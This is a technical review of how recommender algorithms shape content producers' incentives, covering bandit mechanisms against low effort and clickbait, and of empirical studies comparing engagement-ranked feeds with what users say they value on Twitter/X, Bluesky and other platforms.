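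The usual model of such learning is the multi-armed bandit. In each round the platform picks one option, or "arm", observes the result and adjusts its later choices. *LOLA* (2024) applies this model to content, treating each item as an arm with a fixed click rate. The platform has to balance showing items that have done well against trying items it knows little about. The UCB algorithm does this by adding a bonus to each arm's estimated reward, with a larger bonus for arms the platform has tried less often. Regret is the reward from always picking the best arm minus the reward the platform got. In a low-regret algorithm, average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

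### Why slow learning discourages effort

*Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, first released in 2023 and published in 2026) treats the arms as producers who can change what they make. In each round one user arrives, and the platform chooses a producer before it sees that round's content. A producer earns 1 if the platform picks them, and content of quality $q$ costs them $q^c$ whether or not anybody sees it. Producers value each round at $\delta$ times the round before, and they commit to their whole sequence of content at the start.

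The platform uses one of two standard low-regret algorithms. Under LinHedge, the probability of picking producer $j$ among $P$ producers is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\frac{\exp(\eta_t U_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\eta_t U_k)} + \frac{\gamma}{P}$$

Here $U_j$ is the total enjoyment this user would have got from all of $j$'s past content, and $\gamma$ is the share of rounds in which the platform picks at random. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets how strongly past content affects the choice. LinEXP3 uses the same rule but observes only the content it showed, so it estimates the rest.

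Both algorithms normally use a learning rate that falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. This stops the platform from overreacting to a few results, but it also means that one good video does less and less to raise its producer's chance of being recommended later. Suppose $\delta = 0.9$, $c = 2$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\eta_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$. In round 10,000 the learning rate is 0.01, and a video of quality 0.1 costs 0.01 to make. It raises the chance of a recommendation in each later round by at most 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0009. After discounting, all later rounds together are worth 9 to the producer, so the total gain is at most 0.0081, which is less than the cost, and the producer would do better to make nothing.

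The same comparison gives an upper limit on quality in any equilibrium under LinHedge, where $T$ is the number of rounds (Theorem 1):

$$q_t \le \left(\eta_{t+1}(1-\gamma)\,\frac{\delta(1-\delta^{T-t})}{1-\delta}\right)^{1/(c-1)}$$

With a long run still ahead, the formula gives these limits:

| Round | $\delta = 0.5$, $c = 2$ | $\delta = 0.9$, $c = 2$ | $\delta = 0.9$, $c = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
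| 100 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0081 | 0.09 |

Producers can keep quality up for longer if they are patient or if modest quality takes them little effort (a higher $c$), but the limit falls towards zero in every column. Some platforms might instead fix the learning rate at about $1/\sqrt{T}$ for all $T$ rounds. With a million rounds, quality in the middle column would then be at most 0.0081 from the first round. LinEXP3 has a looser limit that also falls towards zero.

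User welfare can't exceed quality in this model, so it disappears too. The algorithms still have low regret, because regret compares the platform's choices with the best producer available, and every producer is poor. Hu and colleagues don't expect real platforms to run these exact algorithms. They conclude that a platform has to react to producers faster than it would if it were only learning about fixed items.

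### Other learners and other producers

Whether a platform should react quickly depends on what it wants to prevent. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, recommend reacting slowly. They are concerned with agents who act against their own immediate interest to mislead the learner, such as a buyer who refuses a fair price so that the seller's algorithm will offer a lower one. If the learner waits $D$ rounds before using what it observes, an agent with discount factor $\delta$ will give up at most $\delta^D/(1-\delta)$ in any round to influence it. With $\delta = 0.9$ and a delay of 50 rounds, this limit is about 0.05.

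Delay weakens the link between what producers do now and their later reward, so it discourages both deception and investment in quality. Hu and colleagues say that, for this reason, delay would fail to produce good content in their model. In the cost-weighted test for a signal, slow learning acts like a smaller reward per point, which reduces effort on both quality and gaming. A platform whose signal mostly rewards exaggerated titles would therefore do less harm if it learned slowly.

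The choice of algorithm also affects how much effort producers make. *Robust and Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2023) considers UCB and a simpler method that usually recommends the producer that looks best but sometimes tries one at random. Under both, a producer whose natural quality is below a benchmark can keep a constant share of recommendations only by making up the difference through effort. If the benchmark is 0.7 and the producer's natural quality is 0.5, keeping a 30% share takes effort averaging at least 0.06 per round over a long run. An impatient producer may decide that staying visible isn't worth this effort. Algorithms that test every producer and then commit to the best performer can fail to require sustained effort, since a producer can work hard during the test and do less afterwards.

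All these results assume that producers act separately. *Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* (2024) studies producers who can communicate. They agree on a strategy that gives each of them about the same number of recommendations and leaves the platform with little revenue. No producer gains much by breaking the agreement alone, and the result holds for any low-regret algorithm the platform uses.

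### Removing producers whose quality falls short

A higher learning rate might seem the obvious remedy, but Hu and colleagues find that it puts even the existence of a symmetric equilibrium in doubt. They add a punishment instead. When content differs only in quality, their algorithm PunishHedge follows LinHedge's rule but permanently drops any producer whose quality falls below a threshold, which they set just under

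$$\left(\frac{\delta}{P}\right)^{1/c}$$

If the run is long enough, there is only one equilibrium. In it, every producer makes content exactly at the threshold in every round except the last, when quality is zero because producers have no future rounds to lose (Theorem 4).

With ten producers, $\delta = 0.9$ and $c = 2$, the threshold is about 0.3. Meeting it costs a producer 0.09 a round. In return, the producer keeps a one-in-ten chance of a recommendation in the next round, worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 today. Quality therefore stays near 0.3 in round 1,000,000, while with LinHedge alone it would be at most 0.0081. A stricter threshold could backfire. At 0.4, the cost would be 0.16 a round, so ten producers could not all gain by staying and some would accept removal.

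Quality alone isn't enough when users have different tastes. In a second version, the platform also prescribes a single mix of features, such as the average taste, and removes any producer who departs from it. All producers then compete for the same audience with the same content. A third algorithm, PunishUserUtility, gives each producer their own target and recommends to each user the producer whose target suits them best. It removes a producer if their content gives any kind of user less utility than the target would. The platform picks the targets that maximise welfare, considering only targets that producers would rather meet than be removed.

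Suppose two producers face two equally large audiences with unrelated tastes, with $\delta = 0.9$ and $c = 4$. The formulas give the following welfare, with the thresholds set as high as they can go:

| Arrangement | Welfare per round |
|---|---|
| LinHedge, round 1,000,000 | at most 0.20 |
| Both producers make the average mix | 0.58 |
| One producer serves everyone with the average mix | 0.69 |
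| Each producer serves one audience | 0.82 |
| Upper limit for any algorithm | 1.73 |

One producer serving everyone does better than two making the same thing, because the larger audience justifies more effort. Specialising does better still here. If the two tastes were closer together (less than about 66 degrees apart when drawn as arrows), the best targets would involve no specialisation, however many producers there were. Hu and colleagues leave open how much of the gap to the upper limit a better algorithm could close, but they show that the gap disappears as $c$ grows without limit if there are at least as many producers as kinds of user.

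These guarantees require the platform to see, after each round, the content of every producer it has not yet removed, including those it didn't recommend, and to know what each kind of user would get from that content. The platform also has to know how patient producers are and what quality costs them. Hu and colleagues leave open whether punishment can work when the platform observes only the content it showed.

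Permanent removal also makes the platform's mistakes irreversible. If the platform misjudged 1% of acceptable videos, only 37% of diligent producers would remain after 100 rounds. A threshold applied to each item separately would make mistakes less harmful. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* considers a minimum quality for exposure as an alternative to matching viewers with their favourite category regardless of quality. With such a minimum, some viewers receive content that isn't worth their attention, but the audience they add encourages producers to improve it, which benefits viewers who care more about the category.

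### Screening out exaggerated titles

In these algorithms, producers choose how good their content is. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) instead holds quality fixed and lets producers choose how clickable an item looks. Each item has a fixed value after the click, $v$. At the start, its producer picks a click rate $s$ between 0 and 1, for instance through the title and thumbnail, aiming to get as many clicks as possible. The platform has to learn both $v$ and $s$, and it observes the value only when somebody clicks.

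The platform likes clicks on valuable items but dislikes a mismatch between the click rate and the value. One way to write its payoff is

$$u(s, v) = sv - \lambda(s-v)^2$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the mismatch. The platform's preferred click rate is then $(1 + 1/(2\lambda))\,v$. With $\lambda = 5$, it wants an item worth 0.8 to have a click rate of 0.88, which gives a payoff of 0.672. At a click rate of 1 the payoff drops to 0.6.

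The problem remains even if the platform knows everything about the items. If the platform always shows the most valuable item, its producer can raise the click rate to 1 and lose nothing. Ranking by the platform's own payoff may not help. Suppose the next-best item is worth 0.7. Even at its ideal click rate, it gives the platform only 0.51, so the best item still ranks first with the most exaggerated title its producer can write. The platform loses 0.072 each round, so its total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

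As a remedy, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose UCB-S, which combines the UCB method with a threat to remove items. It keeps a range of plausible figures for each item's click rate and value, and shows the item with the highest plausible value. It permanently removes an item if none of its plausible click rates matches the rate the platform would want for any of its plausible values. An honest producer is very unlikely to fail this test. If the platform has removed every item, it picks among them at random.

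In a run of 50,000 rounds, the producer of the item worth 0.8 can get 14% more clicks per showing by raising its click rate from 0.88 to 1. But if the estimates are close to their true values, the test would detect the exaggeration after about 6,600 showings, when the producer would have about 6,600 clicks. An honest producer whose item was shown throughout would collect 44,000. Ranking alone never puts those later clicks at risk, because a better-placed item keeps its position however much its title exaggerates.

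Small exaggerations persist because the platform can't distinguish them from noise. In every equilibrium, the producers of the most valuable items stay within a constant multiple of $\sqrt{K\log T/T}$ of the desired click rate, where $K$ is the number of items and $T$ the number of rounds. The platform's total regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, so with a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on average loss per round falls almost tenfold. No mechanism can guarantee much better, because each has regret at least of order $\sqrt{KT}$ in the worst case.

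Producers of weaker items exaggerate more. The platform shows their work less often, so it collects less evidence against them and they have less to lose. Kleine Buening and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated four producers who adjusted their click rates in small steps over 20 runs of 50,000 rounds. Under UCB-S, the producer of the best item moved close to the desired rate, while the others stayed further above it. Under ordinary UCB, all four click rates stayed close to 1. UCB-S did worse than UCB at first because it removed the exaggerators and had to choose at random, but its regret fell well below UCB's once producers had adapted.

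The platform's target includes some exaggeration. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the target click rate is twice the value, capped at 1, and UCB-S would remove producers whose click rates are too low. How well the method serves users therefore depends on how heavily the platform penalises misleading them.

### Trial views for new items

New items have no record, so platforms often give them a trial audience and promote those that do well. Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, treats the trial as an incentive as well as a source of information. A newcomer chooses $\mu$, the probability that a viewer responds well, before release. The platform guarantees $n$ views and promotes the item if enough of those viewers respond. Let $P(\mu)$ be the chance of passing and $P'(\mu)$ its slope, meaning how much a little more quality raises that chance. If passing brings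 $H$ further views and a cash bonus $B$, and the producer gets a share $\alpha$ of the revenue from engagement, the reward for a little more quality is

$$\alpha\,[\,n + H\,P(\mu)\,] + (\alpha\mu H + B)\,P'(\mu)$$

The left-hand part comes from views that the producer expects anyway, and the right-hand part from improving the odds of promotion. For a trial of ten views with a pass mark of three good responses, the odds are:

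| Chance that a viewer responds well | Chance of passing | Rise in that chance per extra percentage point of $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.6 points |
| 22% | 39% | 3.1 points |
| 50% | 95% | 0.7 points |

Producers have little reason to improve when nearly all of them meet the pass mark or nearly all miss it, so raising it can reduce effort. Nguyen also finds that guaranteed views work best when they come as early as possible, because producers value later views less and the chance of passing depends only on the number of views. Producers choose quality once in this model, so they can't pass the trial and then lower it.

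Trial views take up users' time, so a platform can't expand them indefinitely. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, October 2026), prompted by a wave of AI-assisted explainer videos, illustrates the problem with a toy model whose parameters are all invented. Items pass through three rounds of trials with a fixed total of views, and 5% of new items are initially good. When ordinary content multiplies the supply tenfold, good items make up about 12% of those that reach the top pool. When the added content is designed to pass the trial, the share falls to about 7% after only a threefold increase. More trial views would not help much in the second case, because the trial measures the wrong thing.

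### Training a ranker to anticipate producers

A platform that regularly retrains its ranking model can also predict how producers will respond to the next version and account for this during training. Eilat and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Performative Recommendation*, do this to keep content varied. As in the exposure game, the ranker scores an item by how well its features match the user's estimated taste. Producers shift their item's features towards the average taste of the users who might see it, to raise its average score among them. They incur a penalty of $k$ times the squared distance the item moves.

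This makes content converge. Suppose two videos have nothing in common and both appeal to an audience whose average taste lies halfway between them. Diversity, measured as 1 minus their similarity, starts at 1. After one round of changes, the paper's formula for the response gives a diversity of 0.03 if changes are easy to make ($k = 0.1$) and 0.71 if they are hard to make ($k = 2$).

Platforms usually add variety by rearranging the finished list, which doesn't change what producers make. Eilat and Rosenfeld instead choose the ranker that maximises

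$$\text{accuracy}(X) + w \times \text{diversity}(X')$$

where $X$ is the present set of items, $X'$ is the set they predict producers will offer in response to that ranker, and $w$ is the weight on diversity. The ranker can slightly alter its estimates of users' tastes so that different producers have reasons to move in different directions. This works only if the items' potential audiences differ. When the same users might see both of two items and changes cost nothing, the items become identical whatever the ranker does.

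They tested the method on Yelp reviews by 236 users of 1,520 restaurants, with ten rounds of retraining and simulated responses from the restaurants. A separate neural network trained on the reviews predicted how much each user would like a restaurant after it changed. When restaurants could change easily, a ranker trained only for accuracy lost about 40% of the diversity in its top-ten lists, and rearranging the lists helped only slightly. The ranker that anticipated the restaurants' responses kept diversity at or slightly above its starting level, with accuracy at most 0.02 lower on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking.

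When Eilat and Rosenfeld allowed accuracy to fall to about 0.9, the anticipating ranker doubled the initial diversity. At the same accuracy, a ranker that rewarded variety among present items kept only about 80% of the initial diversity. The anticipating ranker's advantage depended on continuing to reward diversity, which dropped as soon as they removed the reward. When items were hard to change, the simpler ranker eventually caught up, because present items were then a good guide to future ones.

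The objective accounts for how varied the items will be but not for how much users will like them. Eilat and Rosenfeld explain that predicting future relevance would require knowing how changing an item alters users' opinion of it, which is a difficult causal question. A platform that wanted to discourage exaggerated titles in this way would have to answer that question.

### Whether the platform observes enjoyment

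Each method corrects producers' behaviour only on what the platform measures. Hu and colleagues assume the platform observes enjoyment directly, but acknowledge that a real platform may have to infer it from clicks, likes or comments. If it does, punishment can make users worse off. When the producer in the cost-weighted test raises its click score at the lowest cost, enjoyment falls by 0.2 points for every point gained. A threshold of 1 point would therefore lower viewers' enjoyment by 0.2 points per video. If the recommender learned slowly, the producer's shirking would spare viewers most of that loss.

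Nguyen's model has the same limitation. It counts any measured engagement as success, treats work on titles and thumbnails as part of quality, and assumes there is no manipulation. A well-designed trial in that model makes producers try harder at whatever earns a good response.

UCB-S goes further because it checks one measurement against another. It can repair the mismatch between clicks and enjoyment if it records enjoyment after the click. If it records watch time instead, a moreish video passes the test as long as its click rate fits the time people spend on it. The platform would then correct the title but still reward videos that people regret watching.

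Surveys could supply a better measure, but they reach few viewers. In the example of the item worth 0.8, the platform needed about 6,600 showings to detect the exaggerated title when it learned the item's value from every click. If only one viewer in a hundred reported the value, the same test would need about 216,000 showings, so the producer could exaggerate throughout a run of 50,000 rounds without being caught.

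## Measuring how far engagement departs from what users say they value

Researchers can assume how much viewers value a video when they build a model, but they have to measure it when they study a real platform. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* recommends combining records of behaviour with direct measures of well-being.

The researcher also needs a feed to compare with the engagement-ranked one. The fixed-catalogue loss is the gap between ranking by engagement and the best possible ranking by enjoyment, but nobody knows how to build the best ranking. Researchers therefore use some other feed, $K$, often a chronological one that shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. Since the best ranking is at least as good as $K$,

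$$L_{\text{fixed}}(C) \ge W(K, C) - W(S, C)$$

If users like $K$ better than the engagement feed, the difference is a minimum estimate of the loss. If they like the engagement feed better, the loss could still be large. Suppose users would rate the chronological feed 5, the engagement feed 5.2 and the best possible feed 7. The engagement feed is 0.2 points better than the chronological feed but 1.8 points worse than the best possible feed.

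### How the Twitter audit worked

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 American adults through CloudResearch Connect, a site where people do paid online tasks. Participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 accounts.

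A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each participant's engagement-ranked home page and covered the page so the participant couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets, shuffled together.

For every tweet, they rated how angry, anxious, happy or sad the author seemed and how much the tweet made them feel each of those emotions. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter (yes, no or indifferent). If they considered a tweet political, they judged its leaning, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right.

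The audit measures value by whether users say they want to see similar tweets. Their answers are closest to judgement on reflection, but they also resemble choice in advance because the question is about what Twitter should show next.

For each participant, Milli and colleagues subtracted the average answer for the chronological tweets from the average for the engagement tweets, then averaged these differences across participants. Because everyone rated both feeds, a person who rates everything generously doesn't distort the comparison. The results are in standard deviations (SD), where 0.1 SD is a tenth of the typical spread between participants' averages for the chronological feed.

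### What participants wanted and did not want

The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one. The figure for happiness from political tweets comes from the supplement to the preprint by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

| Engagement feed minus chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets only |
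|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD | −0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |

Overall, participants slightly preferred the engagement feed's tweets, but they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The two feeds contained similar numbers of political tweets, so the engagement feed's advantage presumably came from other subjects.

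Both differences are modest. On a scale where yes counts as 1, indifference as 0 and no as −1, the preprint's figure for all tweets is a gain of 0.023 points, equivalent to about two tweets in a hundred moving from indifferent to yes. The loss on political tweets is 0.065 points, equivalent to six or seven in a hundred moving from yes to indifferent. Even so, the engagement feed's political tweets averaged 0.47, well above indifference.

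The engagement feed also had more tweets expressing hostility towards the other political side, about 11.6% compared with 8.5% in the chronological feed (a difference of 0.24 SD). Its tweets made readers feel worse about the other side (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (+0.08 SD).

If enjoyment means pleasure in the moment, the result is less clear. The engagement feed made readers both angrier and happier, and the audit gives no way to weigh one against the other. The feed's political tweets made readers angrier but no happier, so these tweets look worse than the chronological feed's by either standard, unless people enjoy being angry.

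The sample was younger and more likely to support the Democrats than American Twitter users overall. Participants also had to consider every tweet, whereas someone scrolling normally can skip most of them.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed from the ten tweets that each participant most wanted, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed scores best on the question used to build it, but that score isn't an independent test. On the other questions, its tweets were less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement feed, and they made readers happier.

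The drop in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A feed built from stated preferences could therefore show people more of what they already believe.

Because the question allowed only three answers, many tweets tied, and the researchers first broke ties at random. When they instead favoured tweets without hostility towards the other side, hostile content fell sharply and people didn't see more content from their own side. However, this tie-break adds a social goal that the participants hadn't stated.

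A yes also doesn't show how much somebody wants a tweet, so the survey, like engagement counts, can hide a niche item that a few people value enormously. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so a platform with a much larger pool might do better.

### Comparing feeds with people's values

Another approach is to ask people about their values in general. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 American users of X about values such as caring for others and respecting tradition. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, then calculated how closely these matched each user's own.

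The average correlation between people's values and those in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between people's values and those that X's ranking made more prominent was −0.15. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, but in a repeat study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

One possible cause is that people reply to posts they object to. Participants' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies did so much less, and X gives replies far more weight than likes. The evidence on individual behaviour is thin, since the study recorded 961 actions from 149 people and only about 65 of those actions were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

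A mismatch in values also doesn't necessarily lower enjoyment, since someone who values kindness may still enjoy an argument. The study therefore measures a different gap from the Twitter audit, and one can't convert a correlation of −0.15 into a loss of user welfare.

### Whether coming back shows enjoyment

Platforms can respond to this kind of survey evidence by pointing out that users come back. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement*, a summary published by the Integrity Institute, a body for people who work on platform safety, reports that users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently show much higher long-run retention than users with chronological ones, and spend more time on the platform. The summary gives no figures, but Milli and colleagues report that Twitter's internal experiments also found that engagement ranking increased time spent.

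If people judge their own enjoyment accurately, retention is useful evidence of it. Suppose 100 users each have an alternative to the feed, and the values of those alternatives are spread evenly between 0 and 10 points. A feed worth 6 points keeps 60 users and a feed worth 7 keeps 70, so the better feed has higher retention.

Habit can reverse that ranking. A feed worth only 5 points also keeps 70 users if habit pulls people back as strongly as 2 extra points of enjoyment would. That is more than the feed worth 6 points keeps, although 20 of the 70 have something better to do.

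Some evidence suggests that retention reflects more than habit. Cunningham reports that platforms have raised retention further by identifying clickbait, spam and other content that attracts engagement but gives users a poor experience. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using survey answers about individual posts in ranking can improve retention. If habit alone brought people back, these changes should make little difference.

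Cunningham also reports that when platforms asked users about content such as nudity, hate speech and partisan posts, the answers were often fairly positive. This is compatible with the Twitter audit, where participants generally wanted the political tweets that Twitter chose for them but wanted the political tweets in the chronological feed more.

A break from the platform could help separate habit from enjoyment, because a habit should weaken during the break. If people paid to leave for a month were then less inclined to return, and no less satisfied with their lives, habit would probably explain much of their earlier use. If they missed the platform throughout and went straight back, enjoyment would be a more plausible explanation, though they might just want to see their friends' news.

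Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, cite two experiments in which people deactivated Facebook, but discuss only their political effects. The 2018 experiment reduced polarisation. The other, during the 2020 election, reduced reported support for Donald Trump, though the effect did not meet that study's threshold for significance. Even with satisfaction data, deactivation experiments measure the value of a whole platform, including its messages, groups and contacts. Isolating the ranking's contribution requires an experiment that changes only the feed.

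### Experiments on live feeds

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Some participants had been using the other feed before the experiment, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

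*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankers with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension either applied one of the rankers to a person's feed or left the platform's own ranking in place. Two rankers reordered posts to favour constructive conversation, two replaced some political posts with others meant to bridge political divides, and the fifth added news from credible sources. Most of the rankers aimed to reduce polarisation, and none was designed to maximise enjoyment.

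On Bluesky, an open social network, researchers could build the feeds themselves. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,000 users over the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The experiment compared an engagement feed, a chronological feed and a "diversified" feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly.

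A fourth experiment, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down within X's algorithmic feed.

| Change to the feed | Engagement | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|
| X: algorithm switched on | Up 0.14 SD | No significant effect on well-being |
| X: algorithm switched off | Down 0.06 SD (not significant) | No significant effect on well-being |
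| Facebook, Reddit and X: five new rankers, pooled | Minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.2, X +0.32 | Experience index down 0.038 SD; no effect on well-being |
| Bluesky: diversified instead of engagement feed | No significant effect on posting, liking or sharing | Greater enjoyment after the election |
| X: hostile posts moved down | No significant effect on time spent | Anger down 5 points and sadness down 4; no effect on calm or excitement |

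The null results on well-being are fairly precise. The p-values that Gauthier and colleagues report imply 95% confidence intervals for the change in well-being that run from a decline of about 0.10 SD to an improvement of 0.04 SD for switching the algorithm on, and about 0.05 SD in either direction for switching it off. But they asked users about satisfaction with life, which depends on much more than a feed, so people could enjoy one feed noticeably more than another without rating their lives measurably differently.

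The two experiments that measured users' experience most directly had opposite results. After the election, Bluesky users enjoyed the platform more with the diversified feed than with the engagement feed, although the university doesn't report by how much. The five rankers that Stray, Baker and colleagues tested made the experience slightly worse on average, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 48th.

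The difference may arise because the studies compared their new feeds with different baselines. The Bluesky researchers built their own engagement feed to imitate those of large platforms. Stray, Baker and colleagues used the platforms' actual rankings, which companies have spent years adjusting to keep users and, by Cunningham's account, to filter out low-quality posts. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own summary for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, suggests two other explanations. The rankers had not gone through a proper cycle of user testing, and seeing more news about political opponents may be depressing.

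These comparisons show that an engagement feed isn't always the one users enjoy most, but they don't establish how large the fixed-catalogue loss is. The experience with the five rankers was slightly worse, but other rankings might do better, so the loss isn't necessarily small.

The X experiment also shows that a chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline, because the accounts a user follows partly reflect earlier recommendations. After people switched the algorithm on, they followed more conservative accounts, and their chronological feeds came to contain 60% more posts from such accounts.

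### Errors in what people report

Survey errors distort a comparison of two feeds only if they depend on the feed. If everyone rates their experience a point too high on both, the difference between the feeds is still correct.

For example, people who want to look good may not admit that they enjoy angry political posts. Twitter's engagement feed had more of these posts, so embarrassment could account for part of the −0.18 SD. However, participants said they wanted tweets attacking the other side, even though that answer could make them look bad. The fairly positive answers about sensitive content that Cunningham describes also suggest that many users are candid.

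Results also depend on when users are surveyed. When researchers moved hostile posts on X, people's emotions changed in surveys shown within the feed but not in surveys after the experiment. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the experience index from the main surveys fell slightly, but there was no significant effect on questions inserted in the feed. A later survey may miss a feeling that has passed, but it may also pick up a general impression that no single moment reveals, or one that memory has distorted.

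Survey results can be biased if the people who respond differ from those who don't. Stray, Baker and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last. They found no sign that dropout differed between the rankers and the control group. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out bias. Suppose a new feed makes half of its users 1 point happier and the other half 1 point unhappier, so the true average effect is zero. If 30% of the happier users and 10% of the unhappier ones respond, the survey will show an average gain of 0.5 points. The overall response rate would be 20%, and the control group's could be the same, so comparing dropout wouldn't reveal the bias.

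Long surveys also cause fatigue. The Twitter audit's questions took about half an hour, and Milli and colleagues excluded 296 of 2,026 completed surveys because participants failed attention checks. This removes careless answers but leaves a sample of people who are unusually patient with questionnaires.

A more basic problem is that ratings of single posts can miss harm that builds up over a session. Suppose someone watches ten clips before eleven at night and ten after, and would rate each clip at 2 points. Her time is worth 1 point per clip before eleven and 3 points afterwards, when she should be asleep. The first ten clips bring a net gain of 10 points and the last ten a net loss of 10. A survey about individual clips would give the same average whether she watched all twenty or stopped at eleven, although stopping would have left her 10 points better off.

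Asking people to judge a whole feed solves part of this problem, because they can take account of repetition and balance, which ratings of single posts leave out. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) interviewed people about what they wanted, built feeds from their answers and asked them to compare these with a baseline feed. They preferred the interview-based feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29%, with no preference in 23% of cases. When people instead specified their wishes through a structured manual process, the split was only 33% to 28%. Comparing feeds still doesn't show whether the person would have been better off closing the app.

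### Why these designs miss the producers' response

All these comparisons use posts that producers made for the existing platforms. The Twitter audit rearranged tweets that were already online. The field experiments changed what a few thousand people saw while almost everyone else kept the usual ranking. A producer with a million viewers has no reason to change their work for 9,386 participants spread across three platforms, and most producers wouldn't know about the experiment. Some rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge added posts from outside the participant's feed, but those posts also already existed.

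These designs, like an A/B test, can therefore help estimate only the fixed-catalogue loss, for content that engagement ranking has already shaped. On the invented video site, once both producers had exaggerated their titles, even a perfect survey would show no difference between two feeds.

Stray, Baker and colleagues suspect that six months was long enough to capture "equilibrium effects", by which they mean users adjusting to their new feeds, not producers adjusting. They expect that a platform that adopted such rankers would reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, partly because producers' incentives would change.

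Milli and colleagues make a similar point about harm. If people have learned to write the angry, partisan tweets that the ranking rewards, those tweets also appear in the chronological feed, so the difference between the feeds understates the ranking's effect. The comparison could also miss a gain in enjoyment, if competition for engagement has led producers to make better posts that now appear in both feeds.

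## Measuring whether producers adapt to the signal

Measuring how producers respond to a signal requires comparing what they make under different rewards. An A/B test on users can't provide this comparison, but researchers have four main alternatives.

| Design | What the researcher compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rule change | Output before and after a platform changes its ranking or pay | Something else may have changed at the same time |
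| Threshold | Output on either side of a cut-off in the rules | It covers only that rule and the producers near the cut-off |
| Producer-side experiment | Producers who get extra exposure at random and those who don't | The extra exposure comes at rivals' expense |
| Simulation | Content that software makes under different rewards | Software may not respond as people do |

A study of a rule change is more convincing if it includes producers who had little reason to react. Suppose a platform starts to reward watch time. Average video length rises from 8 to 11 minutes on channels that depend on recommendations, and from 8 to 9 minutes on channels whose viewers come from elsewhere. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new rule, the rule added 2 minutes to the first group's average. This comparison, known as difference-in-differences, underestimates the effect if the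 second group copies the first.

Even a reliable figure of 2 minutes wouldn't show whether viewers were better off, since the longer videos could be more thorough or just padded. A full study would establish how much content producers make, what kind it is and how much people enjoy it. Most existing evidence covers only one or two of these.

### Whether engagement changes what people post

The largest producer-side experiment took place on Twitter in September 2021. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports on 4.9 million users who tweeted during a two-week period. Twitter chose a third of them at random and multiplied the ranking score of each of their tweets by 16, so that more people saw it. These users didn't know about the boost and couldn't see how many people had been shown their tweets, only the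 replies, retweets and likes.

Boosted users received an average of 724 of these engagements, compared with 269 for the others. The median was 8 in both groups, so most of the extra engagement went to a small number of accounts. In the two weeks after the boost ended, boosted users spent about six minutes more on Twitter than the others, an increase of 1%.

Mummalaneni and colleagues then estimated how the effect of one more engagement varied between users. On average, each additional engagement added 8.4 seconds of use and 0.042 tweets over the following two weeks, or roughly one tweet for every 24 engagements. Most people barely responded, but the most responsive 1% each spent over two minutes longer on the site per engagement. They tended to have older accounts and more followers, and to use Twitter less regularly.

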